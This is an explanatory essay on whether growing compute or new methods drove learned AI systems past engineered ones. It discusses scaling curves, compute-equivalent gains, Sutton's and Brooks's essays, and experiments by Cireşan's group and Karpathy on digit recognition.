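# More Compute or Better Methods: How Learned Systems Overtook Engineered Ones

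## The question: more compute or better methods?

Over the past few decades, programs that learn from examples have displaced programs built from expert knowledge in many areas of artificial intelligence, including object recognition, speech recognition, translation and the game of Go. Over the same period, computers became vastly faster and researchers kept inventing better ways to make programs learn. People in the field disagree about how much each contributed to the change. The question matters for policy as well as for history, because a government that caps the computation going into AI models is assuming that better methods can't easily replace it.

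### Engineered and learned methods

In an engineered method for naming the object in a photograph, people decided beforehand which properties of an image mattered and wrote a program to measure them. A standard example is SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which the computer scientist David Lowe introduced in 1999. It finds distinctive spots in an image and records the directions in which brightness changes around each one. Lowe chose these measurements because they stay nearly the same when an object appears larger, rotated or somewhat brighter. A simple classifier then sorted images by their measurements. This was often a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two groups of examples. So an engineered system usually learned from data only in its last step, and only from the information that the designer's measurements had kept.

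A learned method starts from raw pixels and a large set of images labeled with the correct answers. Training then determines both what to measure and how to weigh the measurements.

Nearly all the learned methods that won were neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights (or parameters), adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function called the non-linearity, whose graph is a curve or a kinked line. Without the non-linearity, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. In a network that reads digits, the first layer takes in the brightness of each pixel and the last gives a probability for each of the ten digits.

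Training begins with random weights. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss scores how bad the output was. Backpropagation calculates, for every weight, how much a small change in it would raise or lower the loss. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first, so a single backward pass covers all the weights. Gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The process repeats with more examples, perhaps billions of times. Nobody in the 1960s knew how to train networks of several layers efficiently, according to *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, from the newsletter Understanding AI. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, though others had found the basic idea before them.

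### Compute, error and how to plot them

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten postcode digits, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt in 2022. The network had 9,760 weights and needed about 64,000 multiplications, each with an addition, to process one image. That makes 128,000 operations, and the backward sweep adds roughly 256,000 more. The network processed an image 167,693 times during training, for a total of about 64 billion FLOP. The largest language models now take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, at least a hundred trillion times as much.

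The quality of the result is measured by its error and its loss. Error is the share of cases that the system gets wrong. Loss is a finer measure that training reduces. For most modern classifiers and language models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over the examples. A network that gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on that image, while one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, even though both answers count as correct. Researchers measure error and loss on examples kept out of training, because networks can memorise the examples they are trained on. In one of Karpathy's runs, the network made no mistakes on its 7,291 training images but got 87 of the 2,007 test images wrong.

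Much of the evidence on compute and methods is plotted with training compute on the horizontal axis and error or loss on the vertical axis, both logarithmic. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. A straight line sloping downwards means that every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If using a hundred times the compute cuts a method's error from 20% to 10%, and the line stays straight, reaching 5% will take another hundredfold increase. Researchers call this line the method's scaling curve, and in practice it flattens out where some loss remains however much compute they use.

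Researchers can lower the error on this graph in two ways. They can give the same method more compute, along with the larger network and data set needed to use it, which moves them along the curve. Or they can change the method, which shifts the whole curve. The horizontal gap between the old and new curves at a chosen error is the factor of compute that the change saves.

### Two explanations of a crossover

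The crossover is the point at which a learned method first outperforms the best engineered method on a task. For object recognition, its date is unusually clear. Support vector machines won the first two annual contests on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, in 2010 and 2011. Understanding AI reports that the second winner barely improved on the first. In 2012, a neural network now known as AlexNet won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to a University of Waterloo lecture.

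One explanation, which might be called the compute explanation, is that the winning method had existed for years and lacked only compute, along with the bigger network and data set that compute makes usable. AlexNet fits this explanation well. It had 60 million weights but the same general design as a network LeCun had described in 1998, which had 60,000. Understanding AI finds few other architectural differences and adds that in the early 1990s no chip could have trained a network as large as AlexNet and no one had enough labelled images. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton likewise describe AlexNet as basically the kind of network LeCun's group had been developing for many years.

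The same lecture also supports the invention explanation, that the extra compute would have done little good without new methods. Bengio and colleagues credit the rise of deep learning to "a series of advances in both architecture and training procedures", and they single out the rectified linear unit, a non-linearity that turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It made deep networks easy to train, and they count it among the advances that let neural networks win at object recognition.

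The University of Waterloo lecture reproduces Hinton's own list of what had been wrong with the earlier networks. The data sets were thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow. Researchers had also started training from badly chosen weights and used the wrong type of non-linearity. The first two problems are of scale and the last two are of method. The list doesn't rank them by importance, and perhaps it couldn't, since the networks may not have worked until researchers had fixed all four.

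The historical record alone doesn't separate the two explanations, because compute and methods improved together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critic

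The best-known argument for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward). Sutton argues that general methods that make use of computation have won by a large margin over 70 years of AI research, ultimately because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract as early as the 1970s, and in vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed features such as SIFT. In all of these cases, Sutton argues, researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps in the short term, but progress then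 levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough comes instead from scaling up computation through search and learning.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week with *A Better Lesson*. He points out that the networks that succeeded in vision are convolutional. Their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, by applying the same small set of weights at every position. He thinks that making a network learn this for itself would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the network's structure and training procedure, and they assemble and label the data. So human ingenuity has moved elsewhere, and Brooks calls it sleight of hand to leave it out of the account. He wants to compare methods by total cost, including electricity, and he notes that chips are improving more slowly. Six years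 later, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he conceded that learned methods had "undeniably worked much better" than earlier methods, but he extended his argument to speech and language. Speech recognisers typically receive sound that engineers' software has already split into frequency bands, and language models receive text that a separate program has cut into word fragments.

Sutton and Brooks disagree less about the facts than the titles of their essays suggest. Sutton grants that modern vision networks rely on convolution and a few built-in invariances, but he thinks this is very little compared with what earlier systems contained. Brooks's example of convolution is also weaker evidence for the invention explanation than it looks, because LeCun's networks already had it in 1989. Convolution helps explain why networks of this kind could work at all, but not why they won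 in 2012 rather than in 1998.

Both essays also tend to blur the distinction between domain knowledge and invention. The rectified linear unit took human ingenuity, as Brooks would insist, but it contains no information about cats or phonemes, and it is the sort of general method that Sutton recommends.

This is why most of Sutton's claim holds even if inventions turn out to have been necessary. He argues that researchers reach for built-in knowledge, that it helps at first, and that it later levels off. That argument is about engineered methods, so it doesn't depend on how the learned ones came to work. His advice to prefer methods that keep improving as compute grows also holds. He even allows for inventions in his account of speech recognition, where he writes that success came once massive computation was available "and a means was found to put it to good use". But the idea that cheaper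 computation was enough would have to be dropped. If somebody first had to find the means, then scaling was necessary but not sufficient, and nobody can use the falling price of chips to predict when the next breakthrough will come.

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, from ICLR Blogposts, draws a similar line between a "soft" reading of Sutton, that reliance on human knowledge has historically lost to reliance on computation, and a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need. If inventions were also necessary, the hard reading would be wrong, but the soft one could still be right. The essay challenges the soft reading on the ground that language models depend on enormous quantities of human writing. Sutton partly agrees. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models use massive computation but also put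 in a lot of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. This objection concerns the source of the data, so it would hold whether compute or invention contributed more to progress.

### Old methods on new computers, and the reverse

The compute and invention explanations predict different results for two experiments. The first runs an old method on a new computer, with a network and data set large enough to use the computer's power. If only compute was missing, the old method should come close to modern results and easily beat its engineered rivals. If inventions were missing, it should fall well short of modern results or fail to train at all. The second experiment runs a new method on an old computer. If the compute explanation is right, the new method should gain little, and the engineered methods of the day should keep their lead.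 If the invention explanation is right, the gain should be large, and learned systems could have overtaken engineered ones years earlier had someone thought of the method.

Karpathy's rebuilt digit reader shows the effects of both compute and methods on a small scale. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and about 90 seconds on his laptop. The speed alone improved accuracy little or not at all: the test error was 4.1%, compared with 5.0% in the original paper on a somewhat different set of images. This is why the network and data must grow too. He then applied modern methods to the same small network and the same data, and the mistakes on the test set fell from 82 to 32. Training took almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly twelve days in 1989, so a little of that gain came from extra compute. For this one task, then, a researcher in 1989 with the right ideas could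 have removed about 60% of the errors. After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going much further would take a bigger computer.

In a stranger version of the second experiment, *ATTN/11* (2026), the programmer dbrll trained a transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, on a 1970s PDP-11 minicomputer. Training took five and a half minutes. The network had 1,216 weights and was trained to reverse a row of eight digits, which an ordinary program does in a few lines. The experiment shows that hardware of the time could run the method, but it is no evidence that the method would have beaten an engineered system at any useful task.

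Both experiments could also give disappointing results if an invention helps mainly at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found signs of this when they compared transformers with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. These were small networks, with at most 29 million weights, so applying the result to current models is an extrapolation. But at small scale, all the inventions they examined together reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 100, far below 22,000. If inventions do help mainly at large scale, part of the progress came from compute and invention jointly, and the share credited to invention depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured.

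## Movement along a scaling curve and shifts of the curve, defined

To credit part of an improvement to compute, one needs a formula for the scaling curve. The usual one for a single method is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large C is. Language models have irreducible loss because even a perfect model could not predict the next word of a text every time. The other term, aC^(−b), is the reducible loss. The coefficient a sets its height, and the scaling exponent b sets how fast it falls. Plotted against C on logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −b.

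Exponents are small in practice. Gundlach and colleagues fitted E = 1.9, a = 86.2 and b = 0.093 to small Transformers of current design. These values give a loss of 4.16 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and 3.73 at 10¹⁸, so ten times the compute removes 19% of the reducible loss but only about 10% of the total. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 1,700 times the compute.

The curve shows the best loss a method can reach at each C, with a well-chosen network size, amount of data and training settings. A badly tuned run lies above its own method's curve. If researchers compare a carefully tuned new method with a carelessly tuned old one, they will credit the new method with some of the improvement that came from tuning.

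### Five changes that lower the loss

| Change | What happens to the curve | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Higher C | Nothing; the developer goes further along it | Movement |
| Lower a | It drops and keeps its slope | Shift |
| Higher b | It becomes steeper | Shift |
| Lower E | It flattens out at a lower level | Shift |
| Longer working range | It continues to values of C where training used to fail | Shift, but a hard case |

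Changing the method can lower E, because a method can have a floor of its own above the limit set by the text's unpredictability. A language model given only the previous word stops improving well above that limit, and a method given the whole paragraph has a lower floor. Gundlach and colleagues instead treat E as a property of the data set that should be the same for every model, since the unpredictability of text doesn't depend on what is predicting it.

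The longer working range is hard to classify because it doesn't appear in the formula. Some methods follow their curve up to a certain size, and then training becomes unstable or stalls. An invention that fixes this may leave the loss unchanged wherever the old method worked, so a comparison at those sizes shows no gain. At larger sizes the old method produces no usable model to compare against. The invention is a shift by definition, because changing the method lowers the loss at a large enough C, but all of the benefit comes from compute that the developer can now use. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements miss much of this benefit. Several changes they tested, including a newer way of rescaling the numbers inside the network, saved only a modest amount of compute but made training noticeably more reliable.

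### Compute-equivalent gain

The size of a shift is its compute-equivalent gain, f(C), defined so that the new method trained with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method trained with compute C. A gain of 3 means that the new method needs a third of the compute.

Let a and b describe the old method, let a′ and b′ describe the new one, and suppose that both have the same E. Matching the losses means

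E + a′(C/f)^(−b′) = E + aC^(−b)

E cancels. Solving for C/f, the compute that the new method needs, gives (a′/a)^(1/b′) × C^(b/b′). Dividing C by this leaves

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/b′) × C^(1 − b/b′)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every amount of compute. This gain is scale-invariant, and a test at any one size is enough to find it. If b′ is higher than b, the gain grows with C and is scale-dependent. If b′ is lower, the gain shrinks as C grows, and the new method eventually becomes worse than the old one.

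If b = 0.1 for both methods and the new one cuts a by 20%, the gain is (1/0.8)^10, or about 9.3. A modest improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows. For the same reason, the gain is sensitive to b. With b = 0.154, the exponent that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 with different data, the same 20% cut would give a gain of only 4.3.

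If b = 0.08 and b′ = 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a millionfold rise in C multiplies it by about 16. An invention that saves half the compute in a small experiment would then save about 97% of it in a run a million times larger.

If the two methods differ in E, the gain can grow without limit. Extra compute barely improves the old method as it approaches its higher floor, while the new method passes that floor with a finite amount of compute. Beyond that point, no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one, so f is undefined.

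The estimated gain from a mixture-of-experts model can depend heavily on whether that gain is assumed to be constant. These models send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks, so most of their weights are unused at any moment. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2, based on earlier studies. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the gain over an ordinary "dense" model rises as a power of compute, which is the form derived above. They predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To test this, they trained a mixture with 0.85 billion active weights on a trillion tokens (word fragments), and it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion weights trained on the same text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent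 Algorithms* (August 2026) cites this result to argue that Gundlach and colleagues, who already attribute most progress to scale-dependent gains, may have understated their case.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain over a stated reference method. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP by a method with a gain of 9.3 has an effective compute of 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. When the gain depends on scale, one also has to specify whether it is calculated from the old method's compute or the new one's. The formula for f(C) uses the old method's compute, but a developer usually knows the new model's compute. As a function of the new model's compute, the gain grows as C^(b′/b − 1). With b = 0.08 and b′ = 0.10, a millionfold rise in the new model's compute multiplies the gain by 32, while the same rise in the old method's compute multiplies it by 16. Both figures are correct, but they can't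 be used in the same calculation.

The choice of reference method can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The gain grew by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but was assumed to stay constant at 2 when measured against dense Transformers.

Many published estimates assume, for simplicity, that gains are scale-invariant. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) multiply a model's number of weights and its amount of data by factors that grow exponentially with its publication date, then calculate effective compute from the two products. They note that progress could also change the exponents, and versions of their statistical model that allowed for this fitted the data nearly as well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use a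 score for general capability in place of loss. In their equation, capability is k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a constant. Adding compute is movement along the curve, and raising the constant shifts the curve. A change in k would make the gain scale-dependent, but they had too little data to test for such a change.

### One crossover, two possible causes

An engineered method is roughly a horizontal line on this graph, because more training compute does little to improve a system designed mostly by hand. Suppose an engineered method makes errors on 20% of cases and a learned method makes errors on 25%. The learned method's error follows a scaling curve with b = 0.1 and no irreducible part. To match the engineered method, the learned method has to cut its error by a fifth.

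The learned method could reach 20% with 9.3 times the compute, with an invention that cuts a by 20% and no extra compute, or with three times the compute and an invention that cuts a by 11%. A list of contest winners would be the same in all three cases. Telling the cases apart requires an experiment, such as running the old method with the new compute.

If the exponents are equal, such an experiment divides the credit cleanly, because compute and invention each multiply the reducible loss by a factor that doesn't depend on the other. With unequal exponents there is no unique division. The invention is worth more after the increase in compute than before it, so its share depends on which change one counts first. (Some statistical studies average over the possible orders, using what are called Shapley values.)

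### Where the definitions are hard to apply

Making a model larger without changing its design is movement along the curve, provided that compute grows too. If the developer enlarges the network but keeps compute fixed, the network must train on fewer examples. This changes how the method uses its compute, which shifts the curve up or down.

The best-known shift of this kind came from a better split of compute between network size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most additional compute into larger networks. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the network 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. This change counts as a shift because the rule for spending compute is part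 of the method, even if the network's design stays the same. Under Kaplan's rule the loss is the sum of two terms, one for the limited network and one for the limited data. The data term falls more slowly, so the curve bends instead of following a single exponent. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, the gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling is almost nil near 10¹⁹ FLOP and reaches a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

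Adding more data of the same kind is movement along the curve. Once the supply runs out, developers have to repeat the data they have, and the curve eventually bends. A new source of text then in effect extends the range over which the curve holds.

Cleaner data shifts the curve, but the gain can shrink as compute grows and eventually reverse. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text, to a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. They tested all the models on the same three outside collections of text, which matters because a model trained on filtered text would have an advantage on a similarly filtered test. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute but the best at high compute, as long as the network was large enough. Filtering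 leaves less text, so a long run has to repeat it many times, and large networks learned something even from the low-quality text. For a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without filtering could become the best policy at around 10³⁰ FLOP, far beyond any current run.

Earlier work supports this. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), unfiltered web data overtook a filtered tenth of the pool at a training budget equal to about 32 passes through the filtered data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) predicts that at 10²³ FLOP the best filter keeps the top 30% of one collection and the top 10% of another, and that both shares rise with compute. The gain from "clean data" therefore varies with compute, even for one filter and one crawl.

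When the horizontal axis shows FLOP, faster chips produce movement along the curve rather than a shift, because they let a developer use a larger C. So do faster kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, saves time and energy without changing the operation count, as Gundlach and colleagues note. There is plenty of room for such savings. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, the 6,144 chips that trained its Beam language model ran at 21% of their theoretical speed during steady training.

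The classification changes when the axis measures dollars. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses "shifting the curve" for anything that makes a given result cheaper, including new hardware and more efficient running. He reports that leading developers regularly find "compute multipliers", mostly of about 1.2, sometimes of 2 and very occasionally of 10, and guesses that the total improvement is about a factor of 4 a year. That figure can't be compared with a rate measured in FLOP, because part of it comes from cheaper arithmetic.

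### How developers measure a shift

A developer can't train a full-sized model twice to test every idea, so Reflection used a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size. Its full-sized model, Beam, has 501 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. The models in the ladder had from about 300 million to 6 billion active weights, all with the same ratio of width to depth and the same number of training tokens per active weight.

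Reflection first trained the existing recipe on each rung and fitted the curve L(C) = E + aC^(−b) to the results, separately for each set of test data. To test a change, its researchers trained the altered recipe on the same rungs. For each resulting loss, they used the fitted curve to find how much compute the old recipe would have needed, then divided that by the compute actually used. This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain at that rung. They ignored differences below 5%, which could come from random variation between runs. With an exponent near 0.1, a 5% saving in compute corresponds to only a half-percent drop in reducible loss, so the fitted curve has to be very accurate.

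They accepted a change if its gain held up across the rungs and it didn't harm stability or results on practical tasks. From time to time they combined many accepted changes, trained the next-larger model with them and made it the new baseline. Testing combinations is important because gains don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four Transformer improvements one at a time, the separate effects implied a joint gain of 3.55x, but reversing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33x.

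The ladder also has to reproduce the final run's data shortage. Beam's training repeated some sources several times, whereas a small model could have used fresh text throughout. Reflection therefore cut the data available to each rung in proportion to its training length, so that every model repeated its sources about as often as Beam would. Otherwise, for the reason Mohri and colleagues found, a strict filter would have performed better on the ladder than in the full-sized run. Beam's loss matched the prediction, on a curve that spanned four orders of magnitude in compute.

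Researchers disagree about how small the smallest models in a scaling ladder can be. Reflection found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active weights. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) obtained clear scaling curves from models of 4 to 34 million weights, but only with a very thorough search for good training settings. They saw no curve when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, but got an accurate one with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28% at 134 million. The search is still practical because a single run at a billion weights takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

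Even good tuning doesn't make distant extrapolation safe. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the Transformer, one that applies a rescaling step called normalization before each block of the network and one that applies it after. Normalizing before was better at the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate E for each version, the curves crossed beyond that range, and normalizing after became better. When they required both versions to share one E, the curves never crossed. Their estimates of E varied widely from one sample of runs to the next, so they couldn't tell from the small runs which assumption was right. They preferred normalizing before because it was better at the sizes they tested and easier to tune. The field had settled on the same version in 2020, after nearly three years and a theoretical analysis of how the two behave at the start of training.

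An acceptance rule like Reflection's works well for scale-invariant gains and for gains that are visible on the lower rungs. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some inventions make small models worse and large ones better. A developer who requires a gain on every rung would reject such inventions.

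## Old neural networks on new computers

*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) was the fullest early test of an old method on a new computer. Its networks were of the simplest kind, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They learned by ordinary backpropagation, with a non-linearity that LeCun had used in 1998. They used neither convolution nor pre-training, a popular technique at the time in which each layer first learns from unlabelled images to pick out common patterns.

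Most researchers thought this wouldn't work. In a plain network with many layers, the correction signal tends to shrink exponentially on its way back from the output, so the early layers barely learn. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether such networks really fail or "just need more training time".

They trained the networks on a graphics card (GPU), a chip made for video games that does many simple calculations at once. It was 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Their largest network took 114.5 hours to train, which would have been about six months without the card. When researchers first tried plain networks on these digits, in the 1990s, ordinary processors were at least 20 times slower, so the same run would have taken ten years or more.

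### A record for plain networks

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The largest network got 35 of the test images wrong, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records were 0.40%, from a convolutional network in 2003, and 0.39%, from a pre-trained convolutional network in 2006. Other groups had been building ever more complex support vector machines and combining them with neural networks.

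The result beat the old records by only four or five images, though Cireşan and colleagues call it significantly better. Chance alone would change a count of 35 errors by about six from one test set to another. The comparison with other plain networks is more interesting. The best of them had reached an error rate of 0.70% in 2003, with a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) of 800 neurons. Seven years later, the simplest design matched the most elaborate ones. Those were also neural networks, so this wasn't a crossover from engineered to learned methods.

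Larger networks generally did better. One with two hidden layers and 1.34 million weights made 49 mistakes after 23 hours of training. As the group added layers and neurons, the count fell to 46, then 41, then 35 for the largest network, which had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights. The largest network took about five times as long to train as the first and made 29% fewer mistakes. The exception was a network with 8.86 million weights, which had nine hidden layers and trained for almost as long as the largest one but made 44 mistakes.

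Cireşan and colleagues counted more than 10¹⁵ weight updates in each training run. At about six operations per update, that is more than 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, around 100,000 times the training compute of LeCun's 1989 digit reader. The group concluded that "hardware progress may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", but added that the future would belong to methods that combine the two.

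### The deformed images

One fairly new part of the method was to alter every image slightly before each pass through the training set, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The program rotated, stretched and slanted the digits, and it applied an elastic distortion that Patrice Simard and colleagues had introduced in 2003 to imitate the tremor of a writer's hand.

In a follow-up paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained seven copies of the 800-neuron network on the original images and seven on deformed ones. Deformations cut the average error from 1.80% to 0.69%, a factor of 2.6. Switching to the large network of 2010, with its longer training, then cut the error by a further factor of 2, to 0.35%.

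It is hard to credit those factors separately, because the large network needed the deformations and the deformations needed fast hardware. The group calls the deformations essential for keeping networks with up to 12 million weights from overfitting, or memorising the training images instead of learning what digits look like. An ordinary processor took 93 seconds to deform the training set once, so the group moved the slowest step to the graphics card as well.

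The experiment supports the compute explanation more strongly if the comparison starts in 2003 than if it starts in 1989. By 2003, researchers already had plain networks, backpropagation and elastic deformations, and the main changes by 2010 were more compute and the larger networks it allowed. A researcher in 1989 would also have had to come up with the deformations.

The deformations also contain human knowledge. The group rotated most digits by up to 15 degrees, but 1s and 7s by at most 7.5, because those two are easy to confuse. Brooks would probably count this as human ingenuity moved from the program into the training data.

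### Convolutional networks, 2011

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, then trained convolutional networks on graphics cards, again with the 1998 non-linearity and plain gradient descent. They again reached an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST and called the task almost solved. They also set records on two harder collections, with error rates of 2.53% on NORB (stereo photographs of toys) and 19.51% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

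These networks differed more from the originals. The group says the biggest difference from LeCun's 1998 design was max-pooling, which passes on only the strongest response in each small patch of the image. On NORB they also put hand-designed contrast filters in front of the network. Without the filters the average error was 4.71%, worse than the earlier record of 2.87%, so their new record depended on an engineered component. The filters made little or no difference on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

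The approach also worked on a practical task. In 2011, a committee of such networks, which averages the outputs of several, won a traffic-sign recognition contest with fewer errors than people made, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of the group. People got 1.19% of the signs wrong. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), from the same group, reports further records in recognizing Latin letters and Chinese characters, and says that large networks of this kind take weeks, months or even years to train on ordinary processors.

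### New methods in the 1989 network

In March 2022, Karpathy ran the opposite test, keeping the network's size and adding modern methods one after another. He started from the postcode reader with 9,760 weights described in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989). The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the old resolution of 16 by 16 pixels and drew the same number of examples as in 1989. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

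| Change | Passes through the training set | Mistakes on 7,291 training images | Mistakes on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1989 method) | 23 | 45 | 82 |
| Logarithmic loss in place of squared error | 23 | 0 | 87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 0 | 72 |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 123 | 43 |
| Dropout, and rectified linear units (ReLU) | 80 | 106 | 32 |

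With the new loss, the network learned its training images perfectly but did no better on the test images. The problem was now overfitting, and the two changes that helped most both make memorising harder. Shifting the images means the network seldom sees exactly the same one twice. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, in this case a quarter of those feeding the layer with the most weights.

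Karpathy credits most of the last step to dropout, because neither training the 1989 version for longer nor replacing its non-linearity with ReLU brought a substantial improvement. This is weak evidence against ReLU, because ReLU mainly helps train deep networks and this one has only four layers.

A count of about 80 mistakes varies by roughly nine through chance, so 82, 87 and 72 are hard to tell apart. The fall from 72 to 43 is much too large to explain that way. It came from altering the training images, as did the largest measured gain in the Lugano experiments. Shifting a picture by one pixel didn't require a modern computer, though the longer training would have taken the 1989 workstation about eight days.

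The new hardware, by contrast, barely improved the accuracy of the unchanged network, although Karpathy's laptop was about 3,000 times as fast as the workstation. Training took longer on a data-centre GPU than on the laptop, most likely because the network was too small to use the chip fully.

### More data for the old network

Karpathy then enlarged the training set about sevenfold, to 50,000 images. The 1989 method made 54 mistakes, down from 82, and the modern version made 24, down from 32. The new methods removed 61% of the mistakes with the small data set and 56% with the large one. The extra data removed 34% with the old methods and 25% with the new ones. Each change helped a little less when the other was already in use, probably because both reduce overfitting.

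The larger data set also took more compute. Karpathy trained the old method on it for 100 passes, or 5 million image presentations, 30 times as many as in the baseline run. That would have taken the workstation about three months. The modern methods on the original data took only 3.5 times the baseline's compute and did much better.

These figures allow a crude estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. If a 30-fold increase in compute cuts the mistakes from 82 to 54, and further increases (with data to match) keep reducing mistakes at the same rate, the old method would need about 2,000 times the baseline's compute to get down to 32. Dividing by 3.5 gives a gain of about 600. This is an extrapolation from two points, and seven more or fewer mistakes at the second point would put the 2,000 anywhere from about 300 to about 50,000. The estimate is also probably too high, because the network stayed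 at 9,760 weights, while a proper scaling curve would let it grow.

Karpathy thought further large gains would require a bigger computer and research into keeping training stable in larger networks. He noted that several well-known inventions, such as normalization, only become relevant in much larger models. He also built a miniature transformer for images, with about as many weights and operations as the 1989 network, and couldn't get it to do as well. Tests at 1989 scale therefore understate the value of inventions like these.

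Ho and colleagues take Karpathy's result as a sign that better training techniques played a significant role in three decades of progress in computer vision. That seems right for a small network with little data. But the techniques that helped here mostly made up for a shortage of images, and a larger collection would have given some of the same benefit. The result doesn't show how much the techniques would help with a million photographs.

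### Was compute the main thing missing?

In his University of Waterloo lecture, Hinton listed the obstacles of the 1980s without ranking the problems of scale against those of method. He did rank them in an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning*. He said that after the mid-1980s work on backpropagation, his group thought they had solved everything, and in a sense they had, but they needed more data and more compute. He called this "the main problem" and the need for better neurons and better ways to prevent overfitting "other little problems", though he added that people had to invent things like transformers to make the approach really efficient.

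In a WIRED interview from May 2019, excerpted on the blog page *geoffrey hinton neural network pioneer* (2019), Hinton gives more weight to method. He recalls that in the 1980s researchers didn't know how to train most deep networks, except on fairly simple tasks "like recognizing handwriting". He says he found a way in about 2005, using a form of pre-training.

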